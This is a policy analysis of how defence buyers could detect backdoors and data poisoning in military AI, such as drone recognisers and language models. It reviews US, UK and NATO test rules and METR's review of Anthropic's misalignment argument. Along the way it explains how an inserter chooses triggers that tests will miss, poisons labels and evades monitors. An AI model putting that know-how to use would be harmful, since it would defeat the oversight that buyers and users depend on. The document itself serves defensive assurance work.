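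Independence is also hard to get. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without communicating. Twenty-four of the programs failed on some inputs, and they failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. For machine learning, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data and fine-tune common base models. It still reports that imperfect diversity helps, since a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In case B, however, two planning tools fine-tuned from the same open-weight model could share the hidden behaviour and agree perfectly.

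*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison that can detect a backdoor without its trigger. The buyer sends the same short stretch of training to several cloud companies and measures how much the returned models differ. Honest companies return similar models, while a model that has also been learning a secret task differs from these. When half the companies were malicious, the method identified 99.6 per cent of them.

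The method works only if the malicious companies do not collude and the buyer controls the data and the training procedure. Few buyers of a finished drone are in that position. The method also would not help in case A, because every honest company would learn the same behaviour from the same false labels.

### The argument premise by premise

The case that acceptance tests will miss a hidden behaviour rests on four premises:

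1. Acceptance tests sample the conditions that the buyer expects.
2. The inserter can predict those conditions.
3. The inserter can choose a usable trigger that lies outside them.
4. Without the trigger, the component performs normally.

If all four conditions hold, a sabotaged model is about as likely to pass as an unsabotaged one, so a pass is hardly evidence against sabotage. A buyer who put the chance of sabotage at one in a thousand before the test should still put it at about one in a thousand afterwards.

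Tests sample expected conditions, partly because resources are limited. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes military tests that use small samples and overlook some scenarios, and argues that testers should also try unexpected inputs. Red teams, which attack a system on the buyer's behalf, specialise in this. Smith (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, explains that ordinary testing compares a system with its requirements, while a red team looks for vulnerabilities even in a system that meets them.

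How much a red team can achieve depends on what it receives. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, set out a method from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, that explicitly covers backdoors. They rate the training data, the evaluation data and the trained model as critical for assessing attacks on the model, meaning that the team cannot assess those attacks satisfactorily without them. The method also requires the team to report what it could not assess. With both datasets and the model, a red team might find the false labels in case A without guessing the trigger, but with only a finished drone it has to guess, though its guesses will probably be better than those tried in a routine test.

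**An inserter can predict what the tests will leave out.** Withholding test data is meant to stop a vendor from tuning its model to the test pictures, but an inserter needs to know only one thing that the pictures will not contain. A labeller who has never seen a test plan can be fairly confident that no test set includes tanks with a red cross between two white bars on the roof.

Keeping test data secret is more useful against triggers that occur naturally. If whoever inserted the behaviour chose a particular kind of terrain or the name of a strait as the trigger, recent material from the region might well contain it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation* notes that the Department of Defense may hold mission data too sensitive to share with developers. Withholding this data makes it harder to train a model, but it helps with testing because the developer has not seen the data.

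**A usable trigger lies outside the tests.** The objector's case is strongest here, at least for the drone. A battlefield trigger has to be physically practical, which rules out most patterns a network could learn. *DETOUR* (2026) requires a physical trigger to work at different distances, from different angles and anywhere in the picture. In experiments on face recognition, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found that earrings and other objects worn off the face failed as triggers. A good trigger also had to be unusual enough not to cause accidental misses, yet common enough not to attract attention. A roof marking must also be visible from the air and simple enough for a crew to paint.

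Suppose these limits left 10 shapes, 12 colours, 5 sizes and 6 positions, or 3,600 possible markings. If testers edited a random marking into each of their 10,000 pictures, the chance that at least one picture contained the trigger would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 94 per cent. To identify which marking was the trigger, they would need perhaps 20 pictures of each, or 72,000 in all. An ordinary recogniser would miss about one vehicle in each set of 20. The sabotaged one would miss about 18 of the 20 vehicles that carried the trigger, far too many to attribute to chance.

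This search is practical, but it succeeds only if the trigger is on the list. If the inserter required two of the markings together, testers would have to try about 6.5 million pairs. The trigger also need not be paint. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), natural objects hid their targets from object detectors with success rates of about 100 per cent in most of the real scenes filmed, even at long distances and extreme camera angles. On a tank, the trigger might be a tarpaulin or a row of fuel cans. Physical limits also don't help in cases B and C, where the trigger is text. Testers could try every place name in a region, but not every phrase that an operational order might contain.

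**Normal performance usually changes little.** Planting a hidden behaviour changes the model's weights, which may make it less accurate on other inputs, as happened with ordinary speed-limit signs in Gu and colleagues' bomb-sticker version. Noticeable damage seems to be the exception. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers in image classification, found that accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1 per cent in almost all cases and by around 2 per cent in the worst.

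A test with 10,000 pictures is large enough to reveal a one-point gap in accuracy between two recognisers, but the buyer has only one recogniser and doesn't know how well a version without hidden behaviour would have scored. If that version would beat the required accuracy by two points, the vendor's recogniser can score one point lower and still pass. Separate scores for each vehicle type, background and season would make a loss of accuracy easier to spot if it were concentrated in a few of them.

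## What United States military test rules require

Since December 2024, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set procedures for operational and live fire testing of military AI. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal its weapons are. According to slides by CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, instructions and manuals set out what a programme must do, while guidebooks advise on how to do it.

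The words "backdoor" and "trojan" do not appear in the manual or its glossary. A rule can still expose a hidden behaviour without naming it, so a buyer needs to know whether any clause would make someone look where such behaviour could be found.

Military testing developed to deal with failures unlike hidden behaviours. The US Air Force founded its Test Center in 1951 to bring scattered testing under one organisation, make it consistent and reduce what the National Academies call unacceptable aircraft mishap rates. Flying an aircraft hard is a good way to find a weak wing spar, because the spar fails in a test for the same reasons that it would fail in service, but a hidden behaviour can stay dormant however demanding the test is.

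### Which models the manual covers

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning "and other advanced types of AI", and provides for an update once test procedures for them mature. Generative AI includes the large language models that write text. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success over many attempts, and its uses include vehicle navigation, automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare.

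Of the three invented purchases, only the drone's object recogniser in case A clearly falls under the manual. The supply planner in case B and the frontier model in case C generate text, as do the models on GenAI.mil, so the exclusion covers them and the manual's specific duties on withheld data, access to weights and data poisoning do not apply. These models must still be tested under the department's separate general instruction on operational testing, 5000.98. Paragraph 4.1.b of the manual nevertheless lists hallucinations, a typical fault of language models, among the problems that a test plan must account for. The mention may be left over from a wider draft.

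The exclusion is defensible, because compulsory tests that don't work would waste money and give false comfort. But it means the department's most detailed AI test rules apply to the kind of model testers already understand best.

For models that the manual does cover, the relevant clauses differ in force:

| Paragraph | Provision | Wording | Value against a hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2.b(1) | Test data withheld from the developer | "will" | Low unless the data happen to contain the trigger |
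| 3.2.b(2) | Tests of the model on its own, including under attack | "may" | Could include a search for triggers |
| 3.4 | Data poisoning in live fire testing | "must" | Depends on how testers read the clause |
| 3.7.a, 3.8.a | Access to training data, specifications and trained models | "must" | High if someone inspects them |
| 4.1.b | Test cases that account for malicious poisoning | "must" | Limited to triggers that testers can imagine |
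| 4.1.c | Advice on contract access to weights and training methods | "will" | High if the contract follows the advice |
| 4.3.b | Support for safeguards such as reverting to an earlier version | "must" | Only after discovery |

### Test data that the developer never sees

Under paragraph 3.2, an independent test dataset shares no examples with the development data. The programme manager must appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test datasets. The independent data must represent operational conditions, use existing material such as defence planning scenarios, and include some examples unlike the training data.

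These rules are sensible for measuring accuracy, and testing against planning scenarios set in the right region could also reveal a trigger that occurs there naturally. But no planning scenario would include an invented trigger, such as a particular roof marking.

Paragraph 3.3 requires testers to define how much testing is enough. It suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. If a drone will fly over snow, testers can learn from the comparison with the environment that the test pictures lack snow, but not that they lack a marking that no vehicle yet carries.

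Comparing the test data with the training data is more promising. In case A the training set contains the marked vehicles, because the recogniser had to learn the behaviour from them. The department's guidebook for developmental testing mentions a research method, set difference combinatorial coverage, that can find combinations of features present in one dataset but missing from another. This method might expose the marking, but only if someone had recorded roof markings as a feature.

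The manual also allows synthetic test data, so a test team could edit thousands of candidate markings into its pictures, but the team is not required to do so.

Under paragraph 3.2, testing "must" cover the model outside the drone, but the paragraph lists only what those tests "may" include. The optional items include evaluating the model as a standalone component and tracking its security under adversarial attack, so a programme could apparently satisfy the paragraph with a modest accuracy test. A trigger is much easier to look for in the model alone, because a computer can test it on thousands of pictures in the time a drone takes to fly one pass.

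The manual sets firmer requirements for testing the model inside the complete system. One requires testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting the model to run on different hardware. This gives them a reason to check whether the weights on the drone are the ones they examined earlier.

### Access to the training data and the weights

The rules do not mention backdoors, but they do entitle testers to information about a model. The programme manager must ensure that testers have access to the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. Paragraph 3.8 adds the trained models and the associated data rights, although it limits the duty to what is "relevant" and needed to evaluate performance. The test strategy must include a data card, which describes where the data came from and how people labelled it, and a model card, which describes the model's abilities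 and limits. The test team must include experts in AI or autonomous capabilities.

In case A, the training data are more useful to an inspector than any number of test pictures, because this training set has to contain the trigger and a test set may not. Suppose the training set holds 100,000 labelled pictures, of which 200 show a marked vehicle labelled as empty ground. An inspector who rechecked 2,000 pictures at random would find about four of these false labels, along with about 20 accidental errors if the ordinary labelling error rate is 1 per cent. The number of errors would not be alarming, but an inspector who compared the 24 pictures might notice the same marking on four roofs.

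The access rules cover all the material that Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia rated as critical for assessing attacks on a model. But no clause requires anyone to compare the images with their labels for signs of sabotage, or to analyse the weights. The programme must supply the material, but a tester can comply with the rules by using it only to check the vendor's accuracy score.

The contract is another weak point because test organisations can only advise on it, and the programme manager may receive their advice after the main terms are settled. Under paragraph 4.1.c, they "will work with the program manager to inform acquisition contracts". They can recommend access to the developer's computing environment, datasets, model architectures, trained parameters (the weights) and training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results.

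The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that standard contract language on "data" may not include training data, and that standard language on "software" may not include the trained model. It adds that the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement presume that the government will generally not want to pay for data. A programme manager can therefore be required to give testers the model's weights when the contract gives the government no right to demand them. The guidebook suggests inviting bids at several levels of disclosure, so that officials can compare the price of access with the cost of the extra testing they would need without it.

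The manual, including its access clauses, does not mention pre-trained base models. Paragraph 3.2 requires the data plan to define the "pedigree" and "history" within which the developers will train the model, and a strict programme office could read this as covering the base model. But a contractor could plausibly respond by naming the base model and handing over only its own aerial photographs, which would contain no trace of sabotage if it happened at the base model's publisher.

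### What it means to test for poisoning

Paragraph 3.4 comes closest to addressing sabotage directly. Live fire testing of an AI-enabled system "must" include data poisoning, along with other attacks such as evasion with adversarial examples. The glossary defines data poisoning as manipulating the data used in training, validation or testing to produce undesirable outcomes. This definition covers the false labels in case A but not direct edits to the weights, although the same paragraph requires testers to consider the wider "attack surface" of the data, the model and the sensors.

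The paragraph does not explain what testers should do about poisoning. They could poison a copy of the training data themselves, retrain the model and measure the damage, which would show how well the system resists a future attack. The developmental guidebook suggests a similar test, using simulated data with changes that "could cause pernicious learning". Testers could instead inspect the delivered data and model for poisoning that has already happened, which is the only one of the two approaches that would help the buyer in case A.

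The wording allows both readings, but a staged attack is the more natural one because the other items on the list are also attacks that testers carry out against the system. A team could run a careful poisoning exercise, write it up and satisfy paragraph 3.4 without checking the subcontractor's labels.

Paragraph 4.1.b requires test plans to account for conditions that might push a system outside its expected limits, and gives "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning" as an example. The plan must do this by identifying and prioritising test cases within the system's performance envelope, the range of conditions in which it is supposed to work. A red team could use this clause to justify several weeks of adding markings to images, but a hurried programme could probably comply by testing a few corrupted images. In both cases, the tests cover only the triggers that the testers think of.

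Other clauses could limit the damage even if testers don't find the cause. Testers must evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. For example, an operator who still watches the drone's raw video may see a tank that the recogniser has ignored. Testers must also document unexpected outcomes. If a marked vehicle appeared in a trial and the recogniser missed it, the record of that miss could later be the first clue to the cause.

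Paragraph 4.3 requires testers to support monitoring of the fielded system and mentions reverting to an earlier version as one possible safeguard. Reverting would work well against a behaviour introduced by the latest update, but it would not help in case A if the contractor had trained every version on the same false labels, because the older recogniser would ignore the same tanks.

### The developmental guidebook

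The Department of Defense published its guidebook in February 2025 for government teams that test AI during development. It also omits the words "backdoor" and "trojan", but it covers poisoned data more directly than the manual does. One checklist question is whether the data have been evaluated for poisoning, which the glossary defines as deliberate corruption that people may overlook during development. The guidebook also recommends that evaluators characterise a model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs through a cyberattack by an insider or an outsider. All of this is advice, and according to the checklist's introduction, a programme need not answer every question.

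Much of the advice on checking data is to explore it with histograms, box plots and similar summaries. These work well for finding missing values, odd measurements and badly unbalanced categories, but they are less suited to finding careful poisoning than clumsy poisoning. In the example above, 200 false labels would raise the share of pictures marked as empty ground by 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice on a chart. When the guidebook appeared, the department had issued no official guidance on how to meet its own requirement to verify and validate training data, and had published no procedures or standards for verifying and validating trained models.

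The guidebook warns that conventional statistical test designs tend to overestimate how predictable a model is and to miss its worst behaviour. It therefore recommends red teams and searches in which each result determines the next input. Such a search needs gradual changes in the model's output to guide it, such as a recogniser's confidence falling steadily as a picture approaches some bad condition. A well-made trigger may cause no such change until nearly the whole pattern is present.

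Several of its other techniques deserve a closer look, because a programme office might easily mistake them for protection against sabotage.

Metamorphic testing checks how a model's answer changes when a tester alters the input in a known way. A model should not classify a tank as empty ground because its roof has been painted, so a tester can add a marking and record a failure if the model no longer detects the tank. This method needs no new labels and suits case A well, but it reveals the hidden behaviour only if the tester tries a marking that triggers it.

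Explanation tools show which parts of an input most influenced an answer. A saliency map, for example, might show that a recogniser relied on a tank's turret and tracks. For an unmarked tank, the sabotaged recogniser would probably rely on them too, so its map would look normal. The tool becomes useful once someone has a picture containing the trigger, because the map might then highlight the roof.

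Runtime assurance pairs the model with a simpler, more dependable alternative and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor can, for example, check whether the current input lies outside the range seen in training. This check could help if someone had edited the weights to respond to a pattern that was absent from the training data. It could fail in case A, because the inserter put marked vehicles into the training set and the monitor would therefore classify them as within that range.

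Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a model cannot produce a given output under stated conditions. A proof that no roof marking can hide a tank from the model would be stronger evidence than any number of passed tests. But the analyst must first define mathematically every marking and every view of a tank, and the calculations quickly become too large. The guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, and notes that large language models are orders of magnitude bigger.

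The guidebook also covers systems whose models the government cannot query separately or examine inside. Testers should then look for typical machine learning failures through the complete system, using simulation in place of direct access. These failures are sensitivity to small changes, poor worst-case performance, emergent behaviour (unexpected behaviour arising from interactions between parts) and unwanted bias. The list omits deliberate sabotage by the vendor, even though the buyer depends most on the vendor's honesty when it has no direct access to the model.

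### The frameworks of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office

The Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's AI policy, published test frameworks in 2024. They cover the model, its integration into a system, its human users and its performance in realistic missions. The department's developmental guidebook describes them as non-exhaustive material to help testers write and assess test strategies.

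The frameworks list data poisoning as a way for adversaries to attack AI. For integrated systems, they recommend a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack and how. Testers then derive test cases from it and add automated searches for new weaknesses. A threat model for case A could list the labelling subcontractor as a possible inserter and prompt an audit of its work. Threat modelling is probably the most useful idea in the American test guidance for the problem of hidden behaviours, because it starts from people with access instead of a list of inputs. The guidebook cautions that developing and updating threat models usually takes considerable expertise and money.

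The frameworks also recommend comparing one model with another, giving testers early access to training data, and recording changes to the dataset. A record of changes might show that somebody relabelled 200 pictures, but it would not reveal labels that were false from the start. To address problems in the field, the frameworks recommend phased deployment and continuous monitoring. Deploying a few drones in a limited role can expose ordinary faults before the whole force depends on the drones, but an enemy who controls the trigger for a hidden behaviour can wait until the rest are deployed.

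### Who is supposed to look for sabotage

Defenders of these rules can fairly reply that operational testers have a different job and must do it in limited time on expensive ranges. Investigating suppliers takes intelligence and legal powers that a test team lacks, and analysing a model's weights takes specialists. On this view, test rules should cover effectiveness and security rules should cover sabotage.

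This division of labour would work if the security rules covered the task. The manual refers programme managers to the department's cybersecurity risk framework and to separate documents on certification and survivability testing. The developmental guidebook leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a forthcoming cyber test guidebook. It has one sentence on the problem of suppliers, which says that software assurance "will need to be aware" of supply-chain issues affecting data, models and tools. The digital office's frameworks refer testers to the department's cybersecurity test guidebook, whose version 2.0 dates from 2020.

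Software assurance, as programmes commonly practise it, is poorly suited to detecting hidden behaviours in machine learning components. According to research cited in the developmental guidebook, many defence software projects use the code scanners Fortify, SonarQube or both. These scanners find errors in program code, such as undefined variables and unreachable instructions, but do not detect sabotaged weights.

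The guidance on cybersecurity approval is circular. According to the guidebook, permission to operate a system on military networks depends partly on avoiding data poisoning, and developmental testing can support this and other certifications. The test team may therefore assume that the security office is handling poisoning, while the security office relies on the test team's data checks. If those checks consist of histograms, both offices can do their work properly without anyone looking for a trigger.

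Neither the operational manual nor the AI guidebook contains an explicit order to examine training data and weights for hidden behaviours. A newer document may have closed part of this gap. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the department had released a manual on cyber testing during development. A manual can impose duties, while a guidebook only advises, so a programme office would do well to check the new manual for such an order.

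### The rules in late 2026

The operational manual took effect on 9 December 2024, and its exclusion of generative AI was written as a temporary measure. The Department of Defense (2025) finished a companion guidebook on testing autonomous systems in September 2025. The department changed its name that month, but the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering still lists the AI guidebook as available guidance on its *DT&E of Software Guidebook* page.

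The office responsible for the manual has become much smaller. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The armed services continue testing through their own agencies, but the director approves exceptions to the manual for programmes on the office's oversight list, and a smaller staff has less time to question test plans that address poisoning only briefly. Reduced supervision matters most for clauses that leave a lot to judgement, such as 3.4 and 4.1.b.

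Acquisition reform adds time pressure. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that a "Warfighting Acquisition System", designed for speed, would replace the Defense Acquisition System. The manual explicitly covers systems bought through the old process, but it also covers those from "other non-standard acquisition systems", so it probably still applies under the new one. Even so, a search for triggers is easy to drop from a tight schedule, because it usually finds nothing and skipping it does not affect the accuracy score.

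Test specialists have moved away from relying on a single decisive trial. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, argue that the department should treat testing as a process that starts early in a system's life. Early involvement would help against hidden behaviours, since testers could see the labels before training and press for access before the contract is signed. But the law of acceptance has not changed, so evidence that arrives after acceptance is still less useful to the government.

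Congress has asked for a more uniform approach. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 gave the department until June 2026 to form a team to assess AI models, and until June 2027 to produce an assessment framework. In March 2026 the department also issued a request for a system to evaluate AI. Sections 1512, 1513 and 1532 of the act concern security and suppliers. The framework under section 1533 could fill the largest gap in the present rules if it covers generative models and requires someone to inspect weights and training data for sabotage. A programme office that accepts a language model in December 2026, six months before the deadline, cannot count on having the framework.

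## Assurance cases and the British and NATO rules

American test rules mostly prescribe activities, such as testing on withheld data. British defence engineers rely more on the assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is fit for a stated use. The best-known kind is the safety case, which Britain made compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The British armed forces use safety cases for aircraft, ships and weapons. The developer usually writes the case because it knows the system best. The buyer or an independent assessor then checks it for flaws.

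An assurance case is structured as a tree. The top is one claim about the whole system, supported by an argument that several smaller claims would together establish it. The smaller claims split in the same way until each is narrow enough for a test result or a record to support it directly. A reader who doubts the top claim can trace that doubt to a particular piece of evidence and ask who produced it.

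### A case for the drone's recogniser

In case A, the buyer would like the top claim to be "this recogniser contains no inserted behaviour". Anyone inserting a behaviour must do so through the training data, the weights or the architecture, so the argument can cover each in turn and then add an examination of the finished model.

1. Nobody planted false examples in the training data.
   - The labelling subcontractor's quality records (supplier)
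   - The prime contractor's recheck of 2,000 labels (supplier)
2. Nobody tampered with the weights.
   - The documented history of the base model (supplier)
   - The log of the training run (supplier)
   - A match between the file that training produced and the file on the drone (supplier and buyer)
3. The architecture and its code hide nothing.
   - Design documents (supplier)
   - A code review (buyer)
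4. The finished model shows no sign of a hidden behaviour.
   - The score on an independent test dataset (buyer)
   - The results of a search for triggers (buyer)

Five of the nine pieces of evidence come from the supplier's side alone. A sixth, the check that the file on the drone matches the original, also depends on the supplier's side. Engineers make this check by comparing the two files' hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The buyer can compute the hash of the file on the drone but has to get the original's hash from the contractor.

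In case A, only the labelling subcontractor is dishonest. Its quality records are worthless, but the prime contractor's recheck is still valid. As before, a sample of that size would probably include a few of the 200 falsely labelled pictures among the 100,000. If nobody notices the marking those pictures share, the contractor will sign the top claim in good faith even though it is false.

If the prime contractor is dishonest too, the buyer cannot rely on any of the five pieces of supplier evidence. The contractor could even hand over a copy of the dataset with the false labels corrected, so that the buyer's own recheck would find nothing. The matching hashes would show only that the drone runs the file the contractor chose to deliver. The code review still gives the third claim some support, but the first two have none, and the case rests on the fourth. A good test score is hardly evidence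 against sabotage, so the fourth claim depends on the search for triggers, which is only as good as the detection tools. At most, the buyer could truthfully claim that its testers looked for a trigger by certain methods and found none.

More records from the same supplier don't help much. Suppose three records each have a one in ten chance of being wrong through honest error, independently of each other. The chance that all three are wrong is then one in a thousand. But a dishonest supplier can falsify all three, so a buyer who thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that the supplier is dishonest should put the chance that all three are wrong at slightly over one in a hundred. Adding more records from that supplier would not bring the chance that they are all wrong below one in a hundred.

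### AMLAS

The Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for writing the machine learning part of a safety case. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages has activities, documents to produce and an argument pattern for the team to fill in.

In the first stage, the team would take a danger from the drone's safety analysis, such as a patrol driving into tanks that the drone missed, and work out how the recogniser could contribute to it. In the second, the team would turn this into measurable requirements, perhaps that the recogniser must find 95 of every 100 vehicles, in snow as well as sunshine. In the third, the team would show that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The fourth stage covers training and the reasons for the team's design choices. In the fifth, the team would check the model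 against the requirements, using data that the developers have not used. The last stage covers installing the model in the drone and monitoring for conditions that it cannot handle.

The third stage is the most likely to expose the sabotage in case A, since the false labels make the data inaccurate. But a team would normally cite a low error rate as evidence that the data is accurate, and so few false labels would hardly change that rate. The second stage has a deeper problem, because its requirements come from dangers that safety engineers foresee, and the sabotaged recogniser can meet every requirement.

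AMLAS is designed to show that competent people did their work properly, and it largely assumes that their records are true. This is reasonable for honest mistakes. If a team forgets about snow, the omission is unrelated to what the verification data contains, so a separate set of pictures has a fair chance of exposing it. But someone inserting a fault deliberately can read the published method and put the fault where none of the six stages would detect it, so the method as it stands is not suited to sabotage.

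Its defenders can reply that a team can add security claims to the same tree, alongside the safety claims. For example, the data stage could include the claim that no single firm could falsify a label without another firm's work exposing it. The evidence would come from two firms labelling every picture separately. If each firm makes honest errors on 1 per cent of pictures, they will disagree about roughly 2,000 of the 100,000. They would also disagree about the 200 sabotaged pictures, where one firm would have marked a vehicle and the other empty ground. A reviewer going through the 2,200 disputed pictures would have a decent chance of spotting the roof marking, and an inserter would need accomplices at both firms to prevent this.

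This reply is right about the structure, but the added claim helps only because the evidence no longer depends on one firm's honesty. A security claim supported by another signed statement from the same supplier leaves the tree as weak as before. For some claims, nobody can supply good evidence. In case B, the contractor can add a claim about the base model's original data but may have no evidence to support it.

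### What JSP 936 requires

The main British rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Part 1 is a directive that uses "must" for duties and "should" for recommended practice. It applies to far more models than the American manual. Its examples include object recognition for surveillance, logistics planning and some uses of large language models, so it covers cases A and B. It probably covers case C too, although it excludes common office tools when their output poses little risk. The directive binds the ministry's own staff, who have to pass its requirements on to suppliers through contracts.

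The risk owner is the official who answers for the risk of using a system. Under paragraph 6, risk owners must judge whether the evidence justifies the reliance that users will place on the AI. Under paragraph 166, before a team reuses or retrains an existing model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have enough information to understand the risk, including the model's known weaknesses. In case B this duty arises before fine-tuning begins, when rejecting the base model still wastes little work. Paragraph 166 sets no minimum for this information, so much depends on the risk owner's judgement. A strict risk owner could reject a model whose training nobody can document, while a lenient one could accept the publisher's model card.

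Paragraph 113 adds a check for AI or data from abroad. Each major branch of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must be satisfied that the foreign AI or data meets UK policy, even if British staff will train the model further. The policy requires AI to be "reliable, robust and secure", but the document the officer must obtain is a statement of ethics assurance, which need not include any technical analysis of the model's weights.

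The ministry must require suppliers to show that they have the people, processes and experience for the job. AI from outside must warrant as much confidence as AI made within the ministry. Under paragraph 198, project teams may have to set up extra assurance work of their own where a supplier's evidence falls short. A supplier that builds on third-party software, which the directive defines broadly enough to include data, must develop "compelling arguments" that using it has not undermined confidence in the result. In effect, the supplier must make an assurance case. In case B, the arguments would have to cover the open-weight base model.

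Paragraph 202 deals most directly with deliberate insertion. Teams must assure and document the provenance of all training and test data, partly so that the data "does not contain adversarially introduced vulnerabilities". This goes further than the American manual. But provenance is weak evidence against the inserter in case A. A complete and truthful record would show that the subcontractor labelled the pictures on certain dates, even if 200 of the labels were false. It would help investigators after the system had missed a tank.

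The paragraph also concerns data, so it does not reach someone who edits the weights after training. Other paragraphs cover that route in general terms:

- Teams must analyse reasonable security threats, and the analysis should include the development environment and the supply chain (paragraph 79).
- They must tell the risk owner about all remaining known vulnerabilities (paragraph 81), which a well-hidden behaviour is not.
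- They must analyse security risks peculiar to AI, with data poisoning as the example, and include them in the wider safety cases (paragraph 196).

The last of these adopts as policy the defenders' reply to the criticism of AMLAS. None of the paragraphs requires a search of the finished model for triggers.

The directive has no fixed list of evidence for acceptance. Verification must cover the conditions of use, including realistic edge cases, and teams must show that the system behaves safely on inputs outside those conditions. They must also keep separate verification data, which an independent team uses to check the model. Access to data, algorithms and models "should" be considered in contracts, but this is not compulsory, so a team can follow every compulsory rule and still take delivery without a right to the weights. An official can cite paragraph 206 to refuse a system, because it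 bars the ministry from adopting AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

### From directive to practice

The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due about now.

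Part 2 contains the guidance, but outsiders cannot check whether it includes checks for hidden behaviours. *Supporting Resources* lists it as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the general public. That page is from a training tool made with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm. Another page of the tool, *The UK's AI Principles*, recommends the five-question primer in Part 2's first appendix as a starting point for project teams. Both descriptions suggest that Part 2 is more about ethics than sabotage.

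Dstl's influence is easier to see in Part 1. The directive takes its four tests of good data from a 2021 survey of machine learning assurance by Rob Ashmore of Dstl and Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of York. AMLAS uses the same four tests. The test of accuracy covers whether labels are correct, but the directive only recommends these tests.

Suppliers have had somewhat more guidance since the Defence AI Centre, which gives technical direction within the ministry, published its AI Practitioner's Handbook. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the handbook as an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and support it with evidence. It is less clear whether officials can judge that evidence. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, argues that recent reforms have made British procurement faster without necessarily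 addressing what is peculiar to AI. It recommends that the ministry become an "intelligent customer" and help a market for independent assurance grow. This matters a great deal for hidden behaviours, because the effectiveness of paragraphs 166 and 202 depends on how well officials judge whether the evidence is good enough.

### NATO

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to test and assure military AI throughout its life, and urges them to protect it from manipulation and sabotage, but leaves each country to find its own methods. A certification standard for responsible AI would be more concrete, and according to the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing one in late 2024, along with best practice for managing risk.

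A common standard could save a lot of work, because one thorough audit of the labelling firm could serve every allied army that bought the same drone. But if the certificate rested on the supplier's own declarations, every army would be exposed to the same errors and omissions. Britain, at least, could not rely on an ally's approval alone, because paragraph 113 requires its own officer to be satisfied about models from abroad.

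### METR's review of a supplier's argument

Few suppliers of military AI publish their assurance arguments, but the developers of frontier models have begun to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in part that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The argument is set out as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, much like the upper levels of an assurance case.

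Claim 8, that the "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", comes closest to addressing hidden behaviours. It is discussed in less than a page, while Claim 1, about whether models have strong covert abilities, is discussed in about nine. Claim 4 concerns severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts and that nobody has found. The company concedes in its limitations that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

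METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, tested this part of the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change its conclusions.

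Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

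So the reviewers accepted the top claim but rejected much of the argument for it, which a simple pass or fail would have hidden. Their main reason for reassurance would not apply to the drone, because a model may need considerable ability to cause a catastrophe by itself, while the recogniser in case A needs only to tell a marked roof from an unmarked one. The reviewers also relied on documents that the supplier had written. Careful readers can find gaps in an argument based on such documents, as these reviewers did, but they would struggle to detect a false record.

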